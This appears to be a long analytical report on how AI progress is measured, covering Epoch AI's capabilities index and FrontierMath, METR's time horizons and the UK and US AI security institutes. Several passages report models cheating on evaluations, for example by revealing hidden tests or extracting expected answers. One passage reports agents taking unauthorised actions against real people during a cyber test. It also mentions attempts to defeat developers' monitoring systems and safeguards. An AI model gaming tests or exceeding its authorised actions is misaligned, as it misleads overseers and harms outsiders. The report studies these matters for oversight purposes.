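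The index has known weaknesses. Developers can train for particular benchmarks, and Epoch AI says there is some evidence that makers of open-weight models do so more aggressively. The index may therefore understate the gap between open and closed models. A specialised model may score low despite being excellent in its own field. The claim that a rise from 140 to 150 is as large as one from 100 to 110 follows from the formula, and no one has measured it independently.

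Officials may find the index hard to use. A commenter on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* prefers it to time horizons as a measure of general capability but notes that its scale means nothing to people who don't already know it. According to Epoch AI, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the horizon would double about every four months if that relation still held.

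METR has used progress on the ECI as evidence that AI is speeding up work at Anthropic, according to Mowshowitz's summary of its report in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic has made its own version of the index with unpublished benchmarks, according to the third-party notes in *Epoch AI*. Scores from that version are not directly comparable with the public ones, so one model can have two different scores that are both called ECI.

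### Why old scores move

A model's ECI score can change years after its release, even though the model has not. OpenAI's o1 scores 142.3 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and 142.7 in the later trend table. Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together, so a new result for one model may alter the estimated difficulty of a benchmark, and with it the score of every model tested on that benchmark. Epoch AI also holds the scores of two models fixed. One of them is GPT-5, set at 150, so new evidence about GPT-5 changes the other models' scores instead of its own.

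The 0.4-point change in o1's score is small compared with its 90% interval, 140.9 to 143.7, and equals about ten days of progress at the frontier's rate of 14 points a year. GPT-6 Astra's score changed more, from 167 on Epoch AI's page for the model in September 2026 to 169 in November, which is nearly two months of progress at that rate. Scores from different editions should never go into one chart, because a reader who compared Astra's September score with Claude Fable 5.2's 174 would see a jump of seven points instead of five.

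Epoch AI also changed its statistical method between the two dates. Bogaart and colleagues report that the change moved scores by about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. The new method gives each model a range of plausible values and estimates how likely one model is to be better than another, which a ranking alone does not show. For example, it gives Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

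Outsiders can check the calculation because Epoch AI publishes the code. One outsider, a statistical consultant who had blogged about the index, announced in *Joining Epoch AI and linkpost* that Epoch AI had hired him to manage it from 25 May 2026. He knows the index well but is no longer an independent critic of it. Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index discloses that Google DeepMind funded the paper that introduced the method and that some Google DeepMind researchers are co-authors. Epoch AI keeps full rights over the index.

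### OpenAI's role in FrontierMath

The most serious doubts about Epoch AI's independence concern FrontierMath, its benchmark of original mathematics problems. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch AI keeps almost all the problems private so that developers cannot train on them.

OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had received many of its problems and solutions before announcing a record score on it for its o3 model in December 2024. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about the funding. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, most had believed that only Epoch AI would use their work.

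Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch AI's founders, replied that the contract had barred disclosure until around the time of o3's launch. He accepted that Epoch AI should have made openness with the contributors a condition of the deal, as *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) reports. He also said that OpenAI had made a "verbal agreement" not to train on the problems, and that Epoch AI had a separate set of problems for checking results. Epoch AI then explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to the statements and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50.

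Critics were not satisfied. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, called the messages about the holdout muddled, because one person at Epoch AI had implied that it already existed while another wrote that the team was still working on it. A commenter on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* argued that a written promise would be better than a verbal one because breaking it would carry a greater legal risk. This seems right, although outsiders would find even a written promise hard to verify. In Epoch AI's defence, hard original problems are expensive, and it says it approached several other funders first.

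Nothing in these accounts shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. A holdout set allows a partial test: if a model does much better on the problems its developer has seen than on the held-out ones, something is wrong. But the test is weak while models solve few problems. On Tier 4, a later set of the hardest problems, OpenAI has access to 28 of the 48 private ones and Epoch AI holds out the other 20, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. If a model solves eight and access makes no difference, at least seven of the eight will still be among OpenAI's 28 about 7% of the time by chance, so only a very lopsided result would be convincing.

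Epoch AI now states on its FrontierMath pages who funded the benchmark and who has access to it, and has committed to disclosing research sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry. It still works with OpenAI. Its list of engagements for 2026 includes two further FrontierMath projects with the company, one of them an audit of the data.

### Errors in 42% of the problems

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the FrontierMath problems. It promised corrected scores after a thorough human review. On 12 June, it released a second version, for which it had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Together, these changes affected 42% of the original 350 problems.

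The errors had stood for about a year or more. Epoch AI completed the first 300 problems on 28 February 2025 and the 50 in Tier 4 on 30 June, according to the wiki systems-analysis.ru. An early human review found errors in only about one in 20 problems, according to *FrontierMath v2* (2026) on the marketing blog Digital Applied. The other errors probably survived partly because Epoch AI kept the problems private. This protected the problems from use in training, but very few people could notice a wrong answer.

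Faulty problems lower the score a model can reach. If the official answer is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly gets no credit. Epoch AI puts the error rate in the old version at 43% for Tiers 1–3, so a perfect model would have scored about 57%, and now adjusts the old scores to match:

corrected score ≈ old score / (1 − error rate).

This changes the meaning of a result from the AI Digest survey, in which the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, very close to the outcome of 40.7%. If that outcome refers to Tiers 1–3, the corrected figure is about 71%. The forecasters had predicted the score on a faulty test and probably underestimated AI's mathematical ability.

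Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reproduces posts in which Epoch AI reports higher scores throughout and broadly similar rankings, as expected when all models face the same broken problems. Earlier conclusions about which model was ahead mostly still hold, but statements about how much of the benchmark remained unsolved were badly wrong.

### SWE-bench Verified and the audit of other benchmarks

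SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark on which scores rose from 60% to near 100% in a year, failed in a different way. OpenAI published it in August 2024 as a checked selection of 500 problems from an older benchmark. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions, and that some of the benchmark's problems were in frontier models' training data. The Decoder reported the audit in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

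At least 82 of the benchmark's problems (16%) are flawed, so a model that did not already know the expected solutions should struggle to score much above 84%. Scores near 100% suggest that some models had learned the solutions, and part of the rise in scores may therefore have come from memory rather than skill. The flaws existed for 18 months before OpenAI reported them, and Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" on 3 September 2026, more than six months after the audit.

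Epoch AI has since made such checks a regular product. In October 2026 it launched Benchmark Reviews to audit AI benchmarks and publish information on their quality, Stewart reports in a newsletter. Stewart also reports that GPT-6 Astra found a creative way to break one of Epoch AI's own tests, a board game. Expert labour limits how many benchmarks Epoch AI can review. AI models could take over some of that labour, but when Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on the group's regular tasks for *We tried to automate Epoch*, the best two scored 65% on average.

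SWE-bench Verified is still among the 59 benchmarks in the ECI. The statistical model allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others, which reduces the effect of random errors. But training on the answers raises scores systematically, and allowing for more noise does not remove that bias.

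## One measure kept by a small team: METR's time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, describes a model's capability in hours of human work, whereas the Epoch Capabilities Index has no unit that an outsider would recognise. METR's main figure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which it expects a model to succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., March 2025) introduced the measure and put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time, at about 50 minutes.

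### From timed tasks to one number

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can mark. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do them as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's web page of current values. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If three people finish in 1, 2 and 4 hours, the task counts as 2 hours long. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses an expert's estimate.

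METR then puts the model in a harness and runs it about six times on each task. Software flags attempts that may have cheated, and human reviewers decide how to score them. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

The last step is a curve that relates success to task length. METR (2026) gives the formula in a technical note from March. Let t be the length of a task, h the model's 50% time horizon and β a slope that sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The predicted success rate p can be written as

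p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

When t equals h, p is 50%. A program finds the h and β that best fit the model's passes and failures, giving less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks.

Suppose that a model attempts twelve unrelated tasks, three at each of four lengths, and makes six attempts at each task.

| Task length | Passes out of 18 | Success rate | Curve with h = 2 hours and β = 1 |
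|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 | 89% | 89% |
| 1 hour | 12 | 67% | 67% |
| 4 hours | 6 | 33% | 33% |
| 16 hours | 2 | 11% | 11% |

The model's 50% time horizon, h, is 2 hours, although none of the tasks has that length. Its 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), or 30 minutes.

In a 2-hour horizon, the 2 hours is how long the task would take a person, not how long the model can work alone. The model usually finishes a task several times faster than a person would. Its chance of success also varies among 2-hour tasks, so it isn't 50% on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

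### Who uses the number

According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the time horizon is appealing partly because it puts models from 2019 and 2026 on the same scale, while scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare. The unit is hours of work, which a minister can understand without training.

METR uses the measure in its risk assessments. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. It called this an on-trend improvement, which supported its view that the model was a low-risk step from GPT-5. The UK government's AI Security Institute has built a similar measure for cyber tasks.

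Other trackers and forecasters take the values directly from METR. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* reproduces them, though one sentence on the page wrongly describes a model's value as the longest task it can complete. The writer Ramez Naam says in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that well-known forecasts often rely on the same concept and data, including AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid progress towards superintelligence. The Forecasting Research Institute took its question for experts from METR's chart. An error at METR can therefore reach many accounts that look independent.

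### How METR revised its values

The first revision narrowed the claim by adding "Software" to the paper's title, which is now *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). NeurIPS lists the paper under this title. The current version uses OpenAI's o3 model as its example, with a time horizon of about 110 minutes.

On 29 January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which brought the suite from 170 tasks to 228. Tasks of 8 hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved its tests to Inspect, open-source software from the UK institute. It recalculated the time horizons of only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer available. These are some of the values in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

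| Model | Old suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

Claude Opus 4.5's estimated time horizon rose from 4 hours and 49 minutes to 5 hours and 20 minutes. More importantly, the upper end of its confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. All five new estimates lie within the old intervals, so anyone who had quoted the intervals would have had little to correct.

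The software made some difference too. On the old tasks, moving to Inspect alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon from 289 to 270 minutes and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164. METR attributes most of the overall changes to the new tasks and to random variation between runs.

On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in its program, where a penalty on steep slopes had made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model passes most of the tasks in the suite, so its few failures give little evidence of where its curve should fall. Flattening that curve makes it cross 50% later, which lengthens the horizon. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

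METR handled this openly. It logged the correction on its tracker, published an explanation about two weeks later, and keeps its code and data public. But corrections do not reach every copy of a figure. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR researcher David Rein, introduces the measure using a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which METR replaced less than four weeks after the episode. In August 2026, the Q&A on METR's own tracker still listed GPT-5 at 2 hours and 17 minutes, although the January revision had raised it to 3 hours and 34 minutes.

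The tracker also has gaps. METR added models on 15 dates between March 2025 and 8 May 2026, about once a month, but had added none since by August 2026. Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 had no time horizon values. METR says it has limited capacity, prioritizes tests that inform risk assessments, and does not offer a complete record of the best models.

### Three doubling times from one dataset

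METR's January release gives three doubling times, depending on the first year included. The last column shows the horizon each would imply for a model released a year after one with a horizon of 320 minutes.

| Models released since | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth in a year at the new rate | Horizon a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours |
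| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times | 92 hours |

The 196-day figure is an average that includes the slower early years, and the new suite's version of it still uses old values for models from before 2023. The 89-day figure is closer to the recent pace, but it is based on fewer models and METR published no confidence interval for it. The confidence interval for the 131-day figure is 107 to 161 days.

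The choice of tasks also affects the result. Time Horizon 1.1 lowered the values for GPT-4 and raised those for GPT-5, so the line between them became steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

Even when the tasks stay the same, equal growth in the time horizon may not mean equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. A model's horizon therefore grows from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes was near the start of this easier range, so the rapid growth measured since 2023 may partly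 come from models crossing it.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, also supports the trend. It varied how the analysis treats human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves changed far more. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. If METR overestimates the human time for every task by the same factor, every horizon is too long but the growth rate stays the same.

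Readers can therefore trust the trend more than any single value. Of the three rates, 131 days, or about four months, is the best supported for recent years, while 196 days describes the whole period, so I would not call any one of them the true rate. A doubling time is hard to interpret without its start date, which press reports often omit. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, says the original chart showed a doubling every four months. The March 2025 paper gave about seven months and said only that growth might have accelerated in 2024.

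### Where the measurement ran out

METR's suite has no task longer than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more. A model that passes most of those 31 tasks has a horizon near or beyond the longest task lengths in the suite. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was 11 hours and 59 minutes after the March correction. When METR added a preview of Claude Mythos in May, it could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, and it warned on the tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

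The next problem was cheating, which here means exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task the model put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

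| Treatment of the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The small example above shows why the effect is so large. Suppose the model cheated and got the right result in six of its 16 failures on 16-hour tasks. METR's usual rule counts these six as failures and gives a horizon of 2 hours. Counting them as passes raises the horizon to about 4.1 hours, although they are only six of 72 attempts.

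Each of the three rules has a flaw. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives credit for work the model did not do. Leaving it out left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reported all of this accurately, but a reader who saw only "270 hours" would have been badly misled.

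METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of others, based on the long-term trend and benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. That conclusion may be right, but it relies on OpenAI's scores for its own model and on the assumption that the trend continued, which the test could not confirm.

OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication. METR says it understood the review as a check for confidential information and didn't change any conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

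METR used another measure when it investigated AI research at Anthropic in November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

### Objections to the measure, and METR's replies

Critics object that the tasks are mostly software tasks and unusually tidy. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls them contrived and unrealistic, but credits METR with being open about this. METR partly agrees. It says models do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other fields, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential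 trends with very different horizons, but much of the data was weaker than in the original study.

*Research acceleration*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, estimates how often OpenAI's agents complete real research tasks on their own. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of 2 to 4 hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of 4 to 8 hours. The agents still failed more than half of the 2-to-4-hour tasks in October, although months earlier METR's suite had given public models horizons of 11 hours or more.

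Naam argues from such data that the famous charts are badly misleading and that the gap between them and real work is growing. Applying METR's formula to OpenAI's four percentages gives a rough check. If the typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours in seven months, a doubling time of five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 to 16 minutes. On this evidence, the horizons on METR's chart are much too long for real research work, but the growth rate at 50% is similar. Naam bases his claim of a widening gap on the 80% level, where growth does look much slower. However, the two 80% values are far below the shortest tasks in the data, and OpenAI's figures are self-reported.

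Another objection is that few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which can be much shorter. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was a little over an hour, compared with 12 hours at 50%. METR says the two have grown at similar rates. It does not report a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

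The human timings are the weakest part of the method. METR found that about 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of 3 of a task's estimated true length, and about 80% of staff estimates within a factor of 4. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's data listed the easy version of its author's own task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. Such errors matter most for the tasks with the longest recorded times, because those times are more likely to be overestimates.

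To estimate the effect, METR added random error to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to a dataset with no error. This lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7.6, but METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%. Other errors make horizons too low. For example, METR ignores failed human attempts, and ErnestScribbler found that including them raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

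A few tasks can also determine a model's time horizon. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of tasks lasting 1 to 2 hours, but its horizon was 59 minutes because it failed every task lasting 2 to 4 hours. METR similarly found that removing the 34 public tasks cuts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on a handful of machine learning tasks among them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them.

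METR accepts much of this criticism. In METR (2026), a January note on the measure's limitations, one of the paper's main authors wrote that many people overstate the precision of the measurements. METR has always reported wide confidence intervals, but people rarely include them when they quote the headline figure.

### New tasks in November 2026

METR published a larger update on 20 November, more than six months after adding Claude Mythos to the tracker. In the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also write that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, the update includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and others that are more open-ended. METR found that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

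The new tasks also test judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its researchers score the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

These tasks partly address the complaint that the old suite was too tidy, but they are harder to maintain. A program can mark a coding task thousands of times automatically, but an expert has to read a new evaluation design, and experts may disagree. Longer tasks also make human timings more expensive. Timing three people on a 100-hour task means paying for 300 hours of skilled work to get a single point on the curve, so METR will probably have to rely even more on estimates.

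## A government unit that tests models before release: the UK AI Security Institute

METR and Epoch AI decide for themselves what to measure, and officials are free to ignore the results. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposed that governments do the measuring. Jess Whittlestone was then a researcher at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark, who writes *Import AI*, was already at Anthropic. In 2023 the UK set up what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI). AI companies let AISI test some models before release, which is an important step beyond the proposal.

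### What the 2021 proposal asked for

Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to follow the effects of AI systems already in use, including bias, failures, cases of harm and the spread of AI through each industry. They also wanted governments to follow research, which officials could track through publications, benchmark scores, and the computing power, data and money behind new systems.

Whittlestone and Clark modeled their proposal on a 2019 test of face recognition by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. NIST tested more than a hundred commercial systems and found that accuracy differed significantly between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark wanted tests like this to run continuously, because companies keep changing their systems after an audit.

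They gave several reasons why outside reports would not be enough. Governments mostly learned about AI by convening experts, which was slow and haphazard. Universities and think tanks that published indexes lacked access to government data, and some might not last. Clark was himself a co-author of one such index, the AI Index. Civil servants who did the measuring would also produce findings relevant to upcoming decisions and gain skills that other departments could use. If governments did nothing, they predicted, companies would pay for measurement that served their own interests. OpenAI's role in FrontierMath partly fits that prediction.

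Whittlestone and Clark also warned that their plan could fail if a government created a measurement body with no link to policymakers. They therefore advised starting with small projects that a particular department had asked for.

In a footnote, they ruled out privileged access to companies, so governments would test only what any customer could buy. A government that kept to this rule could not examine a model before its release.

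### Staff, money and access

The UK government established the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025. Its technical team had more than 30 people in May 2024, according to AISI's *Fourth progress report*, and now has over 100, some of them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Few of the trackers described so far are close to that size.

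AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so taxpayers fund it and it answers to ministers. It describes its funding as "substantial" but gives no figure on its home page. It also coordinates the International AI Safety Report, the survey by Bengio and colleagues.

AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. It published its first two pre-deployment tests in late 2024, on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1, both with its US counterpart. Since then it has examined an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 and tried to defeat the systems that AI companies use to monitor their own models internally, both of which required access that ordinary customers don't have.

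For its first two years, AISI shared most of its results only with other parts of government and with the companies. It now publishes far more, including about 40 blog posts between January and late October 2026. It reports results for named models and releases software that other testers can use, such as Inspect, which METR adopted for its own tests.

### The Frontier AI Trends Report

AISI published its first overall account, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. According to the *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, the UK government wanted an accessible summary that would "cut through hype and misinformation" and planned to use it in policy decisions and in its work with developers.

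The report combines AISI's tests of more than 30 models with some outside research. It covers models released from 2022 to October 2025, so its newest evidence was about two months old at publication. In most tests, AISI ran each model ten times on every task. The tasks range from exam-like questions, which software can mark, to simulated computer networks that a model has to attack. In other studies, AISI compared people who had help from an AI model with people who did not.

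| Area | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks at apprentice level | Just over 10% success in early 2024 | 50% success |
| Software tasks that take a person an hour | Under 5% success in late 2023 | Over 40% success |
| Simplified self-replication tasks | 5% success in 2023 | 60% success |
| Open-ended biology questions | Below PhD-level experts in 2022 | Up to 60% above the experts |

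Some of these figures are easy to misread. The biology experts scored 38% on the questions, so a model that did 60% better would have answered about 61% correctly. AISI also found that non-experts with access to a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. This is a ratio of odds, not probabilities, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, the success rate with the model would be 54%, not 94%.

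AISI found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, although this was becoming harder. For one category of harmful requests, breaking one model's safeguards took experts 40 times as much effort as breaking those of a model released six months earlier. AISI found no evidence that models tried to copy themselves or hide their abilities without being prompted to.

The report does not rank models or developers, and AISI keeps the details of its most dangerous tasks secret to prevent misuse. AISI also warns that its tests may understate what models can do.

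AISI's list of posts included no second edition as of 26 October 2026, when the first edition's newest evidence was about a year old. The institute had updated individual results in blog posts. In July, for example, it estimated that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Blog posts are quicker to prepare than a new edition, but readers have to find and combine the updates themselves.

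### How the cyber estimate changed

One of AISI's most useful figures is the doubling time of the cyber time horizon. AISI uses METR's method, but with tasks that test skills such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a computer system. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, describes how the estimate changed. The last column of the table gives the yearly growth implied by each doubling time.

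| Date of estimate | When AISI published it | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | December 2025 | About 8 months | 2.8 times |
| February 2026 | May 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| May 2026 | May 2026 | No new figure, because two models had exceeded both trends | Unknown |

Next to the chart in the Trends Report, AISI had described its first estimate of the doubling time, eight months, as an "estimated upper bound", so the true figure could well have been shorter. It left this qualification out of the executive summary, the part that a minister's adviser is most likely to read.

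AISI describes the fall in doubling time from 8 to 4.7 months as an acceleration. Cyber ability probably did grow faster after 2024, but some of the difference may come from how AISI made the two estimates. The chart in the Trends Report begins with models from early 2023, while the February estimate covers only the period since late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. METR's data showed that a later start date alone can shorten a doubling time considerably. The task lengths also changed, as AISI relied on experts' estimates for the Trends Report but by May had timed people on more than a third of the tasks.

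The February figure stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is removed. It also agrees with the 4.2 months that AISI calculated from METR's data on software tasks. This agreement is useful support because the tasks are different, but it is not fully independent. Both institutions use the same method, so any error in it would affect both figures.

The February estimate remained internal for about three months. Anyone outside government who looked up AISI's figure in April found a doubling time of eight months, though AISI already believed it was under five. Even after the May post, AISI's web pages, including the one with the new estimate, had a link at the top to the Trends Report, which gave the older figure.

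### Where the tests ran out

Two models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, broke the trend. AISI had estimated the 80% time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, at 16 minutes. At one doubling every 4.7 months, growth from 16 minutes to 8 hours would take about 23 months. Less than a year after Sonnet 4.5 came out, Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks of 8 hours or more on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt.

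These results do not give a new doubling time. The suite has only six tasks of that length, and AISI had few human timings for them. Its longest task takes 12 hours, so a model that passes every task could have a time horizon of 12 hours or 100 hours. METR had the same difficulty with Mythos Preview in the same month.

AISI had to restrict the models to measure their time horizons. It limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, counting the text a model reads and writes, and used a simple harness. Without the token limit, the models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. The limit keeps results comparable over time, but the results understate what a well-funded attacker could get from the same model. In a later study, AISI found that raising such limits changes both the measured ability of models and the apparent speed of progress, so the 4.7-month figure applies to progress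 under one fixed token limit.

For a harder test, AISI used cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model must attack in many steps. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step range called "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10, a difference that could easily be chance. The newer Mythos version also completed "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. These networks had no active defenders, and the model started with access to them, so success does not show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

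Close access to Mythos Preview allowed AISI to see an improvement that an outsider with only a list of model releases would have missed. After publishing an evaluation of the model, AISI received a newer version with the same name, which did better. A score can therefore go out of date even when no new product is released.

### Cheating on cyber tests

In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. METR had found the same kind of cheating with GPT-5.6 Sol a month earlier, so the problem extends beyond one model or one set of tasks. AISI's US counterpart has also published research on it.

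Even a small amount of cheating matters when the required success rate is high. In the worked example for METR's formula, a model with a 50% horizon of 2 hours had an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. Suppose that one in ten of its passes at every task length came from cheating and that the testers had counted them. Its honest success rate on 30-minute tasks would be

0.9 × 80% = 72%.

With a tenth of the passes removed, the corrected 80% horizon is the task length at which the measured success rate is 89% (80% / 0.9). On the example's curve, that length is 15 minutes, half the uncorrected 80% horizon.

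AISI did not discuss cheating in its May post on cyber horizons, so readers cannot tell whether cheating affected the near-perfect scores. A constant rate of cheating would shift all the horizons by a similar factor and leave the doubling time almost unchanged. But if newer models cheated more often, uncorrected scores would make progress look faster than it is.

The remedy is to read the transcripts, which record everything a model did during an attempt. AISI has released two programs that help with this, Inspect Scout and Transect. Because a pass or fail is no longer enough evidence by itself, each score takes longer and costs more to produce.

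Testing strong models can also be dangerous. In 2026, agents in a routine AISI cyber evaluation took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident, examined the behaviour of the model involved, Mythos 5, and changed its own security arrangements.

### The US counterpart and its three names

The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute inside NIST. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported a planned new name in late May. Days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a different one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

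The unit's name has changed again. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The unit's official page is now NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The new name also appears in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a 24 November request for comments on draft guidance. Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system. Most of the unit's published work still carries the name CAISI, so anyone searching for its evaluations needs to know all three names.

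CAISI's mandate overlaps with AISI's. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests models for risks to national security, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. According to NIST's job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*, one CAISI team tracks indicators of AI progress and briefs officials. This work is close to what Whittlestone and Clark proposed.

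But CAISI must also promote American interests. Its mandate includes opposing foreign governments' "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of US technology and helping to ensure US dominance of international standards. It must compare American systems with those of adversaries and look for hidden weaknesses in the adversaries' systems. AISI's mission is narrower, which is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks.

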